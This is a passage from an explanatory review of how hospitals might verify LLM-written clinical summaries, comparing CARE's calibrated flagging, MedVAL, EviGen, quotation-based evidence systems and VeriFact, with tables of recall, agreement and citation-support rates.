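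CARE therefore tests the thresholds in pairs. Before looking at any results, it orders a grid of 441 pairs from the most permissive to the strictest. It then goes through them in that order, running a statistical test of whether each pair's true share of missed omissions could be above α, and stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that surfaces the fewest sentences. The order is fixed in advance because, with 441 pairs to choose from, a few bad ones would look good by luck.

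CARE certifies with 95% confidence that the average share of omissions missed is no more than 15%, which requires at least 19 calibration documents. If the true average were exactly 15%, the chance of seeing no missed omissions in n documents would be at most 0.85 to the power n, which is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19. With 18 or fewer, even a perfect result could occur by chance more than 5% of the time, so CARE certifies nothing and shows the entire source.

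Nineteen calibration documents is the minimum, and a hospital would want more. With 25, CARE surfaced about 34 turns of an average ACI-Bench conversation, and with 75 it surfaced about 17. More documents make the test more certain, which allows stricter thresholds and leaves the clinician less to read.

### One visit, checked

Bedi and colleagues publish CARE's full output for one ACI-Bench visit. The patient, Louis, is a 58-year-old man with heart failure who has come in after an emergency room visit. He became short of breath while playing tennis on a hot day, and he admits to sometimes eating salty food. The conversation has 38 turns, and Llama's summary of it has 33 sentences.

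The threshold for this dataset was 0.70. Twenty-seven of the summary sentences scored 1.00. CARE flagged the other six, all from the treatment plan. GPT-5's answer key labelled two of them unsupported: an instruction to monitor blood pressure and report changes (score 0.10), and a statement that a nurse would come in to go over the medicines (0.50). The other four were false alarms according to the answer key. The judge labelled one of these, about scheduling a follow-up appointment, unsupported all five times, while GPT-5 had labelled it supported, so a clinician would have to decide which label was correct.

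CARE would have flagged the same six sentences at any threshold from 0.50 to just under 1.00, but below 0.50 it would have missed the one about the nurse.

For omissions, the thresholds were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for non-coverage. Five of the 38 turns show how they work together:

| Turn in the conversation | Importance | Non-coverage | Surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor greets Louis | 0.00 | 1.00 | No |
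| Doctor gives his age and the reason for the visit | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Louis describes getting short of breath at tennis | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes, but the summary covers it |
| Louis says he takes his medicines diligently | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes, but the summary covers it |
| Doctor notes that he has no vision problems | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes, a real omission |

CARE flagged six turns, including both omissions in the answer key: the remark about his vision and some reassurance about his recent cataract surgery and skin cancer removal. Under review by exception, the clinician would read six summary sentences and six turns and skip the other 59 items.

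The example is fair evidence for the method, which missed nothing in the answer key. But the errors it caught look minor. A missing note that Louis sees well is unlikely to change the treatment of his heart failure, but CARE's calculation gives it the same weight as a missing drug allergy.

### How much is left to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of text and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test documents. The figures below are for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, with α = 0.15. Recall is measured against GPT-5's labels.

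| Source text | Summary sentences flagged | Recall, hallucinations | Source sentences surfaced | Recall, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 3.7 (13.7%) | 87.5% | 15.2 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
| Notes on a hospital stay | 2.3 (13.5%) | 85.7% | 71.4 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.2 (24.4%) | 82.9% | 2.1 (26.4%) | 90.4% |
| All notes from an admission | 8.1 (22.6%) | 94.9% | 235.8 (65.7%) | 90.9% |
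| Biomedical research articles | 1.0 (7.7%) | 86.2% | 122.4 (72.2%) | 92.1% |

Reviewing only the sentences flagged as hallucinations would greatly reduce clinicians' reading, to between 8% and 24% of the summary's sentences, or only two or three per summary for the notes on a hospital stay. Based on the table and each dataset's error rate, roughly 22% to 49% of the flagged sentences would be hallucinated, compared with 4% to 9% of all summary sentences. If people search harder when they expect to find something, as Wolfe and colleagues found with cluttered pictures, clinicians should catch a larger share of the errors in a flagged list than in a whole draft.

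CARE does much worse on omissions. On the three kinds of long text, it listed 62% to 72% of the source for the doctor to read. For a full admission, the list has about 236 sentences, and about 19% of them repeat earlier ones because clinicians copy text between notes. A doctor who has to read that much might as well read the whole record. CARE saves a useful amount of reading only on the short texts, where the doctor has the least to search through.

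The main reason is that a short summary of a long stay leaves out a great deal. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 counted 279 important sentences that the summaries had omitted, about 17 per stay, and two clinicians counted nearly as many. The judge also does not reliably separate these omissions from other sentences. If that sample is typical, only about one in five of the surfaced sentences is a real omission. A stricter definition of "important" could shorten the list, but choosing that definition is more a clinical decision than a statistical one.

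The figure of 8% to 24% for hallucinations also depends on the model that writes the summaries. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, all from 2025, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of the sentences on the two datasets they tried. They suggest the share rose because these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. Hospitals that use newer models should expect their clinicians to review a larger share of sentences than 8% to 24%, at least until someone measures the share for those models.

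Calibration keeps the misses under the limit with almost any judge, but a poor judge requires many more flags. When the judge was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, CARE met the hallucination limit by flagging every sentence in every summary.

Withholding whole documents would be far more wasteful. Bedi and colleagues used the same rule to calibrate two versions of this approach, one that judges a summary by its weakest sentence and one that judges it by its average score. Both met the 15% limit, but they rejected between 28% and 84% of all summaries, including many with no hallucination. The weakest-sentence version rejected the most on the doctor–patient conversations, where it would save little time.

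Software costs little compared with a doctor's time. Bedi and colleagues estimate that summarising and checking a conversation costs three cents, and a full admission 87 cents. In their small study, CARE's flags helped clinicians notice more omissions without lengthening the review. However, those clinicians read the whole summary and source, so the study did not test sending them only what was flagged.

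### Other ways to decide what needs an expert

Aali and colleagues instead train LLMs to grade AI-written medical text by risk, using a method called MedVAL. Each output gets a single grade, which determines how much expert review it needs. Level 1 (no risk) needs no expert review, and at level 2 (low risk) review is optional. Level 3 (moderate risk) requires expert review, and level 4 (high risk) requires an expert to rewrite the text. This is the most explicit version of review by exception among these systems, because it defines a class of text that no clinician has to read.

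MedVAL trains the grader without labels from physicians. The 2024 model GPT-4o writes a clean text and a version with deliberate errors of a chosen severity, then grades both. MedVAL keeps the examples where the grades match the intended severity and trains the grader on them. To test the grader, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs across six tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and translating hospital notes into Spanish. Many of these outputs also contained deliberate errors.

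The most important measure for review by exception is the share of unsafe outputs (levels 3 and 4) that the grader sends to an expert. For GPT-4o, this share fell from 83.5% to 79.2% after MedVAL training, even though the model got better at recognising safe text (from 86.1% to 90.6%) and at telling the four levels apart. The trained model would have given about one unsafe output in five a grade at which expert review is optional or unnecessary. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, flagged 91.9% of unsafe outputs after training, but it also flagged 44% of safe ones.

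A hospital could choose between such models based on how it weighs missed errors against unnecessary reviews. The hospital has to make that choice itself when using MedVAL, which provides no guarantee like CARE's but, unlike CARE, grades harm.

Li and colleagues built EviGen, which predicts an outcome such as an ADHD diagnosis or death within a year and writes a rationale that quotes the patient's record. A program checks that each quotation appears in the note it cites. A second model, based on Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, then estimates the probability that each reasoning step is correct. Li and colleagues adjusted these estimates to roughly match how often steps are correct. EviGen flags any step with a probability below 0.5 and names the likely type of error.

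A cut-off of 0.5 assumes that a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. If a missed error is nine times as harmful, the right cut-off is 0.9. The checks should then flag a step with an 80% chance of being correct, because a 20% chance of the larger harm outweighs an 80% chance of the smaller one.

EviGen's verifier did very well on errors that GPT-4o-mini had planted in the rationales, but the evidence on natural errors is weaker. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write ten rationales for each of 300 patients and ranked them by the verifier's score. An LLM judge found the reasoning sound in 42% of the lowest-ranked rationales, compared with an average of 54% for the rest, but soundness did not rise steadily with rank among the other nine. Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool and say they have not tested whether its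 flags help human reviewers. This is too little evidence to justify having clinicians skip the unflagged steps.

### A limit on the average

CARE's guarantee is an average over documents, so it allows the risk to be much higher for some patients than for others. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have straightforward illnesses and 3% of their discharge summaries contain an unflagged hallucination, while the other half have complicated illnesses and 27% of their summaries do. The average is 15%, so the hospital meets its target, but patients with complicated illnesses face nearly all of the risk. These numbers are invented for illustration.

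The results for omissions vary a lot between documents. For hospital stays, CARE missed 10.4% of omissions on average, but in one summary in twenty it missed a third or more. For conversations, it usually missed nothing, but in about one case in a hundred it missed every omission. In the three kinds of long text, between 56% and 94% of documents had at least one omission that never reached the clinician's list. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover individual documents or groups of patients.

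Supporters of review by exception can answer that full reading doesn't protect individual patients either. A hospital that relies on signatures doesn't know what share of its signed summaries contain an error, and it might be well above 15%. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a signature as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that 15% is acceptable.

Bedi and colleagues chose 0.15 as a moderate value of α for research and say that α should reflect how much risk a clinical setting can tolerate. It should be low where missing content does serious harm, as in a discharge medication plan, and can be higher where a later reader will check the source anyway. A hospital should also compare α with how often its drafts contain errors. If only one draft in ten contains a hallucination, software that flags nothing stays within a 15% limit.

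They also describe a version of the rule that weights documents by severity, but could not use it because their datasets had no clinically validated weights. Even with weights, if an unflagged major error counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.1, a limit of 0.15 still allows unflagged major errors in up to 15% of documents. Protecting against major errors therefore requires a lower α. At α = 0.01, no more than two of 350 calibration documents could contain an unflagged major hallucination. For omissions, the minimum number of calibration documents would rise from 19 to 299. In both cases, the clinician would have more flags to read.

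If a hospital wanted clinicians to write the answer key, one person working at the pace of those who labelled statements for VeriFact would need about 240 hours to label the sentences in 350 hospital summaries. Looking for omissions would take more time. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 write the labels instead, and they put the whole cost of calibration at about $12 per hundred hospital stays. The drawback is that the 15% limit then applies to errors as GPT-5 would label them.

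## The case for attaching source evidence to each item

A flag is a model's output, and it can be wrong. Of the six summary sentences that CARE flagged in Louis's visit, four were false alarms according to the answer key. A clinician who sees only a flag has to trust one model's check of another's output or search the record. Supporters of snippets want to show the relevant passage beside the claim, so that the clinician can compare the two and judge whether the label is right.

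### Finding the passage and deciding what it shows

Mani, Liang and Lipton (2024), in *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs*, split checking a generated sentence into two steps. The reader finds the part of the source that bears on the sentence, then decides whether the sentence is correct. The researchers argue that when the source is an hour-long conversation, finding the passage probably takes more work than judging the sentence. They worked at Abridge, which sells an AI scribe.

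They did not time the two steps separately, but there is reason to expect this. Finding a passage takes longer in a longer source, while the time needed to judge it depends mostly on the passage and the claim. The childhood records in the Duke study averaged about 80,000 words, which would take about five and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute. Clinicians search a record instead of reading it through, but searching is still slow. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which intensive care clinicians spent an average of 15 minutes on the record of a typical new patient and 25 minutes on a complex one.

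Mani and his co-authors built software to locate the evidence for each sentence of a clinical note. They trained small language models, based on RoBERTa from 2019, to score every utterance in a transcript for its relevance to a given sentence. The training data came from 6,862 recorded visits in which annotators had linked each sentence of the note to the words in the conversation that supported it. Reviewers were satisfied with the evidence chosen by the most accurate model for 96% of the test sentences they looked at. This fell to 85% when the researchers dropped or reordered some words in the sentences to imitate noise in hospital systems. Two clinicians who tried the software on real notes said it saved them time, though the researchers present this as informal feedback.

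Judging the evidence can still be harder than finding it when a claim involves interpretation. For the claim that doctors intubated a man because of septic shock, VeriFact found the relevant nursing notes, but a reader had to weigh several of them to decide whether septic shock was the reason.

### From a document's name to a row in a table

The least precise form of evidence is a citation that names only a document. MedAgentBrief provides this when it tags a statement with its source note. The clinician still has to find the relevant passage, which is quick in a short nursing entry but slow in a long guideline.

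Showing reviewers a source passage narrows their search to about a paragraph. Software finds the passage by dividing the source into chunks and searching them, much as VeriFact searches its database. But VeriFact's facts are an LLM's rewording of the notes, so a reviewer who doubts one has to go back to the original note.

The simplest way to get a verbatim quotation is to ask the LLM to copy it, but LLMs sometimes change the text. A safer way is to have the model choose a location and let ordinary software fetch the text. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes this method. Software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs references to the ones it relies on, and the software extracts the text. *Deterministic Quoting*, by mattyyeung, a developer at the medical device company Invetech, explains how to build a similar system. Each chunk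 of the source gets a unique label. The program discards the model's wording of the quotation and inserts the stored chunk with the same label. If no chunk has that label, the model invented the quotation.

A phrase-level link connects part of a sentence to the words that support it, so the reader can see which parts have no support. To create these links, software must first split the sentence into separate claims. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a system that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Given the statement that vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine, a risk factor for heart disease, the system separates the claim about the deficiency's effect from the claim about heart disease risk. It then searches for each claim in the retrieved text and in a database of biomedical relationships, and it may find support for only one. Links between whole sentences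 are coarser. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a research competition in which systems match each sentence of an answer to numbered sentences in a patient's note.

The most precise form of evidence is a structured record entry, such as a row of a medication table that reads "warfarin, 5 mg, 10:00". DOSSIER retrieves such rows to test claims like "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours". An LLM turns the claim into a database query, using the tables' column headings but none of the patient's data. The query then runs on the patient's tables and on a database of general medical facts, which includes the fact that warfarin is a blood thinner. The rows it returns are the evidence. With Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, DOSSIER correctly labeled 75% of 4,250 claims that the researchers had generated from templates.

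The rows are always real, but the LLM's query may be wrong. If the query specifies the wrong drug or hours, the clinician sees real data that doesn't answer the original question. This method also cannot use anything staff recorded only in free text, which includes most of their reasoning.

### What software can confirm about a quotation

Software can confirm that a quotation exists by searching the source for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a slightly relaxed version of this test. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and dashes. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order. This can let a distorted quotation through. Suppose that a note reads "The patient has never reported chest pain at rest". The quotation "The patient has … chest pain at rest" would pass. (This example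 is invented, and most of the models in their study hardly ever used an ellipsis.)

A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim. Anthropic promises that its citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", which means only that the quoted text exists in the document. In a small test that mattyyeung reports, with 60 questions and GPT-4, every quotation was genuine but only 92% were relevant. Some claims may have no quotation at all. Anthropic's system doesn't guarantee a citation for every value extracted from a document, so the company tells developers to check that each value has one.

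Confirming that a quotation fully supports a claim is much harder, because a person or a model has to read the two together and check every detail of the claim. LLM judges can do this cheaply, but they make errors.

### Genuine quotations that leave something out

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University measured how often LLMs support their claims with sufficient quotations. They built a system that answers questions about four American guidelines, which cover high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 guideline subsections. In each set of three, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant guideline sections for each question. All 14 tested models received the same sections, so differences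 in search could not affect the comparison.

The instructions were to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation. Software checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotations alone supported every point in the claim.

The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each check and all earlier checks. The last column comes from another run, in which the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of a short passage. All the models date from 2025 or 2026.

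| Model | Has a citation | Quotation is genuine | Quotation fully supports the claim | Same, with the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
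| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims, but even the best model's quotations fully supported only 78.3% of its claims. The gap was clearest for Claude Opus 5, whose quotations were all genuine but fully supported little more than a third of its claims.

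Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim but lacked some detail. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the week. Less often, a claim made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, or applied it to more patients.

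Long sentences contain more details that need support, which explains some of the difference between models, but not all of it. Among quoted claims of fewer than 25 words, GPT-5.4 fully supported 81% and Opus 5 only 59%.

The missing details were usually in the guideline sections, not made up by the models. When DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for them, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. But a reviewer who wants to know where the twelfth week came from still has to open the guideline and look for it, which a snippet should make unnecessary.

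The original instruction caused part of the problem because it asked for short quotations. The new instruction made quotations about a quarter longer and raised the share with full support for every model except GPT-4.1 mini. Some of the gain may be due to chance. Opus 5 reached 54.0% with the new instruction, but it also reached 43% in two repeat runs with the old one.

The figures also depend on which model is the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations by hand and agreed with DeepSeek V4 Flash on about nine in ten. Among claims with a genuine quotation, using Grok 4.3 as the judge instead lowered the share with full support by 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model being evaluated.

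The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers knew that the guidelines contained the answers. Patients' records are less orderly than guidelines, with repeated and conflicting entries, so models may do worse on them. A claim that a guideline fully supports can also be wrong, since the guideline may be out of date.

### What contradicting evidence adds

According to the DeepSeek judge, only two of the 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation conflicted with that quotation. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the models chose quotations to support their own claims, and nobody had asked them to look for contradicting passages. Finding those requires a separate search of the whole source.

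A supporting passage shows that a claim has some basis, but another entry may still conflict with the claim. A single contradicting passage can be enough to overturn it if the passage concerns the same thing at the same time. Software can also report mixed evidence. The LLM judge in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) has a label for this and scores the strength of the support and of the conflict separately.

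An invented example shows how much depends on which passages the clinician sees. A discharge summary dated 15 May states that a man with diabetes takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. His record has three relevant entries:

- 2 May, clinic letter: "Continue metformin 1,000 mg twice a day."
- 9 May, ward note: "Acute kidney injury. Stop metformin."
- 14 May, ward note: "Kidneys recovering. Restart Glucophage at 500 mg twice a day."

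Glucophage is a brand name for metformin, so the claim is wrong. The dose is now half of what the summary states. Suppose the software misses the last entry because that entry uses the brand name.

| Display | What the clinician sees | Likely decision | What the display hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | 2 May letter | Approve the claim, so he goes home on twice the right dose | The kidney injury and the new dose |
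| Contradiction only | 9 May note | Delete the drug, so he goes home without it | The earlier dose and the restart |
| Both | 2 May letter and 9 May note | Delete the drug, because the later note seems to settle it | The restart |

The letter of 2 May is a true but selective snippet. It is genuine, supports every word of the claim, and was correct when the doctor wrote it. It would pass every check that Zhang and colleagues applied, but it is now out of date, and only another entry can show this.

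Showing both passages is the best of the three options, even though the clinician will probably still make the wrong decision. The clinician can see from the passages and their dates that the drug changed during the stay, which is a reason to check the medication chart. Without the dates, the two passages would appear to contradict each other.

Counting snippets can also mislead. Clinicians often copy medication lists from one note to the next, so the old dose might appear in five later notes. A display showing five supporting snippets and one contradicting snippet would make the claim look well supported, although all five repeat the same old entry. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* covers the same problem in medical literature, where LLMs can give too much weight to several passages from a single trial. Software could reduce the problem by grouping passages that share an origin.

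### When the evidence is an absence

If a summary leaves something out, there is no claim to attach a snippet to, so the software has to start from the source, as CARE does, and show the clinician the missing sentence. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that learns which kinds of sentences clinicians included in summaries they wrote before LLMs were in wide use. It then shows the clinician similar sentences that a new summary doesn't cover.

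Two clinicians reviewed its output for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on an LLM throughout. The averages count omissions that either clinician confirmed. An inherent weakness of the approach is that the software is unlikely to show anything clinicians have habitually left out.

Clinicians also have to check whether the summary already contains the same information in other words, as it did for some of the turns that CARE surfaced from Louis's visit. So they need to see the summary alongside the source sentence.

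LLMs are worse at detecting missing text than added text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites tests outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited one and were good at finding insertions but far worse at finding deletions. One proposed explanation is that LLMs work by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text to relate.

A note can also state that something is absent. Mani and colleagues give the example of "No clubbing or cyanosis", meaning no swollen fingertips or bluish skin. The notes they studied include this line by default unless the conversation raises a problem. Only the whole transcript can fully show that nobody discussed the matter, so no short snippet can support the line.

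DOSSIER returns "Not Enough Information" when its query finds no rows, because staff may have given a drug without recording it. In such cases, software could list the terms it searched for and the notes it covered. This would help a clinician judge how thorough the search was, but it wouldn't show what happened to the patient.

### A passage and a reason

Some systems, including VeriFact, also show a written reason for each label. A reader can check a source passage by opening the note it came from, but a model writes the reason. The reason may include facts that appear nowhere in the record, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at the label.

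Source snippets and model-written explanations are easy to confuse. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), some of the prompts instruct a model to judge a health claim from its own knowledge and then write "a concise evidence passage" about the research. The passage reads like a snippet, but the model wrote it instead of quoting a source. González and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in an AI system even when it was wrong. Researchers have also tested whether genuine snippets have a similar effect on clinicians.

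A stated reason can still be useful if it shows the reader where to look. For example, a reader can easily confirm "The quotation does not give a starting week" by reading the quotation, but "This is consistent with standard practice" gives them nothing to check. EviGen's rationales combine quotations with reasoning. A program can confirm the quotations, but a clinician still needs to judge the conclusion the model draws from them.

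## Can automated checks be trusted to decide what clinicians do not see?

Snippets can only help with items that reach a clinician. Under review by exception, an error that the software labels Supported goes into the record without anyone reading it, so the safety of the arrangement is limited by r, the share of errors that the check flags. Evaluations of these checks usually lead with how often the software's labels match those of clinicians, but a check can do well on that measure and still miss many errors.

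### VeriFact's labels against the clinicians' labels

The final evaluation of VeriFact appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung and colleagues selected 100 patients from a Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012 and used two summaries of each patient's stay, one by the original clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Three clinicians used only the patients' notes to label each of the 13,070 statements in the summaries, and the majority label stood. If all three chose different labels, two more clinicians labelled the statement, and a third helped settle any disagreement between them.

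According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact matched this consensus 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement among clinicians was 88.5%. The best score in the January 2025 preprint was 92.7%, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The final version also included other judges, and HLTH does not name the one that reached 93.2%.

Despite these numbers, the detailed results in the preprint cast doubt on whether VeriFact is more reliable than a doctor. The 92.7% is for whole sentences, while the 88.5% is for single claims, on which clinicians agree more easily. The table compares VeriFact with clinicians on the same kind of text, using VeriFact's best set-up for each kind.

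| Text | VeriFact's agreement with the consensus | Agreement between two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-written, single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| LLM-written, whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Clinician-written, single claims | about 65% | 73.3% |
| Clinician-written, whole sentences | about 67% | 66.6% |

Even this table favours VeriFact, because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with one other clinician, who also makes mistakes. Suppose two clinicians each label 94% of claims correctly and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. So clinicians who agree with each other on 88.5% of claims could each be right on about 94%, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. For whole sentences, the same calculation puts each clinician at about 92%, level with VeriFact. The calculation is rough, since it assumes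 only two labels and unrelated mistakes, but VeriFact appears to lead clinicians only without this adjustment.

### What agreement leaves out

Most statements in an LLM-written summary are correct. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, software that labels everything Supported will agree with the clinicians on 95% of the claims, with an r of zero. VeriFact does much better than that, but one of its strongest set-ups never labeled a sentence in the LLM-written summaries Not Addressed, yet still matched the consensus on 92.1% of the sentences.

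Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact recognised supported statements well. It tends to confuse the two negative labels, but this hardly matters for deciding what a clinician sees, because both raise a flag. But merging the two labels raises VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on LLM-written claims only from 88.8% to 89.3%. For the other 10.7% of claims, VeriFact's labels and the clinicians' labels differ on whether there should be a flag.

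Those disagreements can be missed errors or false alarms, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between them. In the invented batch of 1,000 claims, an agreement rate of 89.3% leaves 107 disagreements. If all 107 were false alarms, r would be 1, but if 50 were missed errors and 57 were false alarms, it would be 0.

Measuring r requires starting from the errors and counting how many the software flagged. Bedi and colleagues did this for CARE. Two clinicians separately marked the unsupported sentences in 46 summaries, and the researchers then checked which of them CARE had flagged, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. CARE had flagged 73 of 83, or 88%, counting a sentence twice if both clinicians had marked it. The share ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the clinician and the type of document.

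That matches the recall in the invented example used to introduce the formula for escaping errors. It is encouraging, but ten missed errors are too few for a precise estimate, and most of the 46 documents had also been used to set the thresholds. The results were worst on doctor–patient conversations. Three or four of the 15 summaries contained an unflagged hallucination according to the clinicians' labels, depending on which clinician was right, but only one did according to GPT-5's labels.

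### Clinicians disagree about what is an error

Chung and colleagues also looked at the statements that at least one of the three clinicians labelled Not Supported. In LLM-written text, two clinicians agreed on only 34.0% of such claims and 31.4% of such sentences. For Not Addressed, the figures were 31.1% and 30.8%.

Choosing statements this way is bound to lower agreement because it removes every statement that all three clinicians called Supported, which is the largest group and the one with perfect agreement. Much of the rest consists of two-to-one splits, where only one of the three possible pairs of clinicians agrees (33%).

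A hypothetical example shows how much of the drop comes from the selection alone. Three clinicians read 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and each clinician judges 94% of both good and bad claims correctly. Any two of them agree on 89% of the claims. At least one clinician gives a negative label to about 211 claims, about 160 of which are good. Any two clinicians agree on only about 46% of those 211 claims.

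The real clinicians did worse than 46%, so selection does not explain everything. If they had recognised unsupported claims as reliably as the invented clinicians do, more of the negative labels would have been unanimous. Across both kinds of summary, at least one clinician chose Not Supported for 3,402 statements. The published agreement rates and the 478 statements on which the clinicians split three ways imply that all three chose it for only about 4% to 8% of those 3,402. Some of this disagreement is confusion between the two negative labels, which would not affect a flag. The rest makes r hard to measure, because clinicians often cannot agree on which errors the software should have caught.

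The clinicians who labelled CARE's summaries had the same difficulty. In 16 summaries of hospital stays, one marked 12 unsupported sentences and the other marked six, with only four in common.

Agreement can be lower still when the source is the medical literature instead of a patient's record. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge health claims posted on Reddit. Software retrieved ten abstracts of randomised trials for each claim, and the experts decided whether the abstracts supported it. The experts had spent four hours in meetings discussing disagreements and refining the instructions. In the last round, which covered five claims, their agreement on the verdict was only 0.124 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

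Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, as it did here. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were "No Relevant Abstracts", and on three of the five claims all the experts chose it. Any two experts therefore gave the same verdict at least 60% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording. One person had written that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods. For other claims no trial existed, sometimes because running one would be unethical or impractical. Joseph and colleagues conclude that medical fact-checking should be a conversation with the person who made the claim, instead of a verdict from a machine.

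A discharge summary is usually more precise than a Reddit post, and the patient's record usually contains evidence relevant to the summary's claims. So the study is better evidence about checks against the literature than about checks like VeriFact. Five claims is also a very small sample, and Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

### Where software does as well as a clinician

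Disagreement among clinicians also strengthens the case for automated checks, because it means a single clinician is a less reliable standard than hospitals tend to assume.

Grolleau and colleagues tested whether LLMs could check discharge summaries for key facts, using the majority vote of seven physicians as the reference. A jury of several LLMs, which also decided by majority vote, agreed with the physicians' vote at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The task was narrow, since clinicians had already chosen the facts and the jury only had to decide whether each summary included them. For this task, though, a hospital would have had little reason to prefer one physician to the jury.

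The results from CARE's labels are more mixed. In the summaries of hospital stays, GPT-5 marked six of the first clinician's 12 marked sentences and five of the second's six, while the two clinicians had only four in common. GPT-5 also marked at least three sentences that neither clinician had. These may be false alarms or errors that both clinicians missed, and only rechecking the records could settle which. In the doctor–patient conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with either of them. One marked 32 sentences and the other 28, with 24 in common, while GPT-5 marked 16 of the 32 and 13 of the 28.

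Yet CARE flagged 91% and 81% of the same sentences using the smaller GPT-5-mini. This was possible because its threshold of 0.70 also catches sentences the judge scores as uncertain, whereas GPT-5 had to answer yes or no. A hospital can therefore raise r without buying a better model, if its clinicians are willing to read more false alarms.

Some results for LLM judges have little bearing on r. *Artificial Authority* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini gave summaries of patients' records nearly the same quality scores as clinicians did, with a correlation of about 0.82 on a scale covering nine qualities. Such a score can help a hospital compare two products, but it doesn't identify which sentence in a summary is wrong. One of the nine qualities is how well the summary cites its sources. A judge needs the cited notes to assess this properly, because without them a wrong citation looks the same as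 a right one.

### Omissions and faulty records

A check that tests only the text catches no omissions (r = 0). If it flagged 88% of the major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues counted, it would catch only 74 of the 370 major errors they found, an overall recall of 20%. Under review by exception, no clinician would review the other 80%.

Errors in the record are harder to deal with, because VeriFact will apply the label "Supported" to a mistake copied from an old note. The clinicians in the evaluation judged statements against the same notes, so they had reason to choose the same label. The error would then count as a success in the 93.2% figure, and no reviewer would see it under review by exception. A doctor who knows the patient might notice it at sign-off.

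Incomplete records mostly cause false alarms. The Boston data contain notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but not ordinary ward notes. The clinicians who wrote the original summaries had read those notes and talked to the patients, so they included many true statements that the data could not confirm. This largely explains why agreement is so much lower in the bottom half of the table. Even with the two negative labels merged, VeriFact matched the consensus on only about 79% of the clinicians' own claims.

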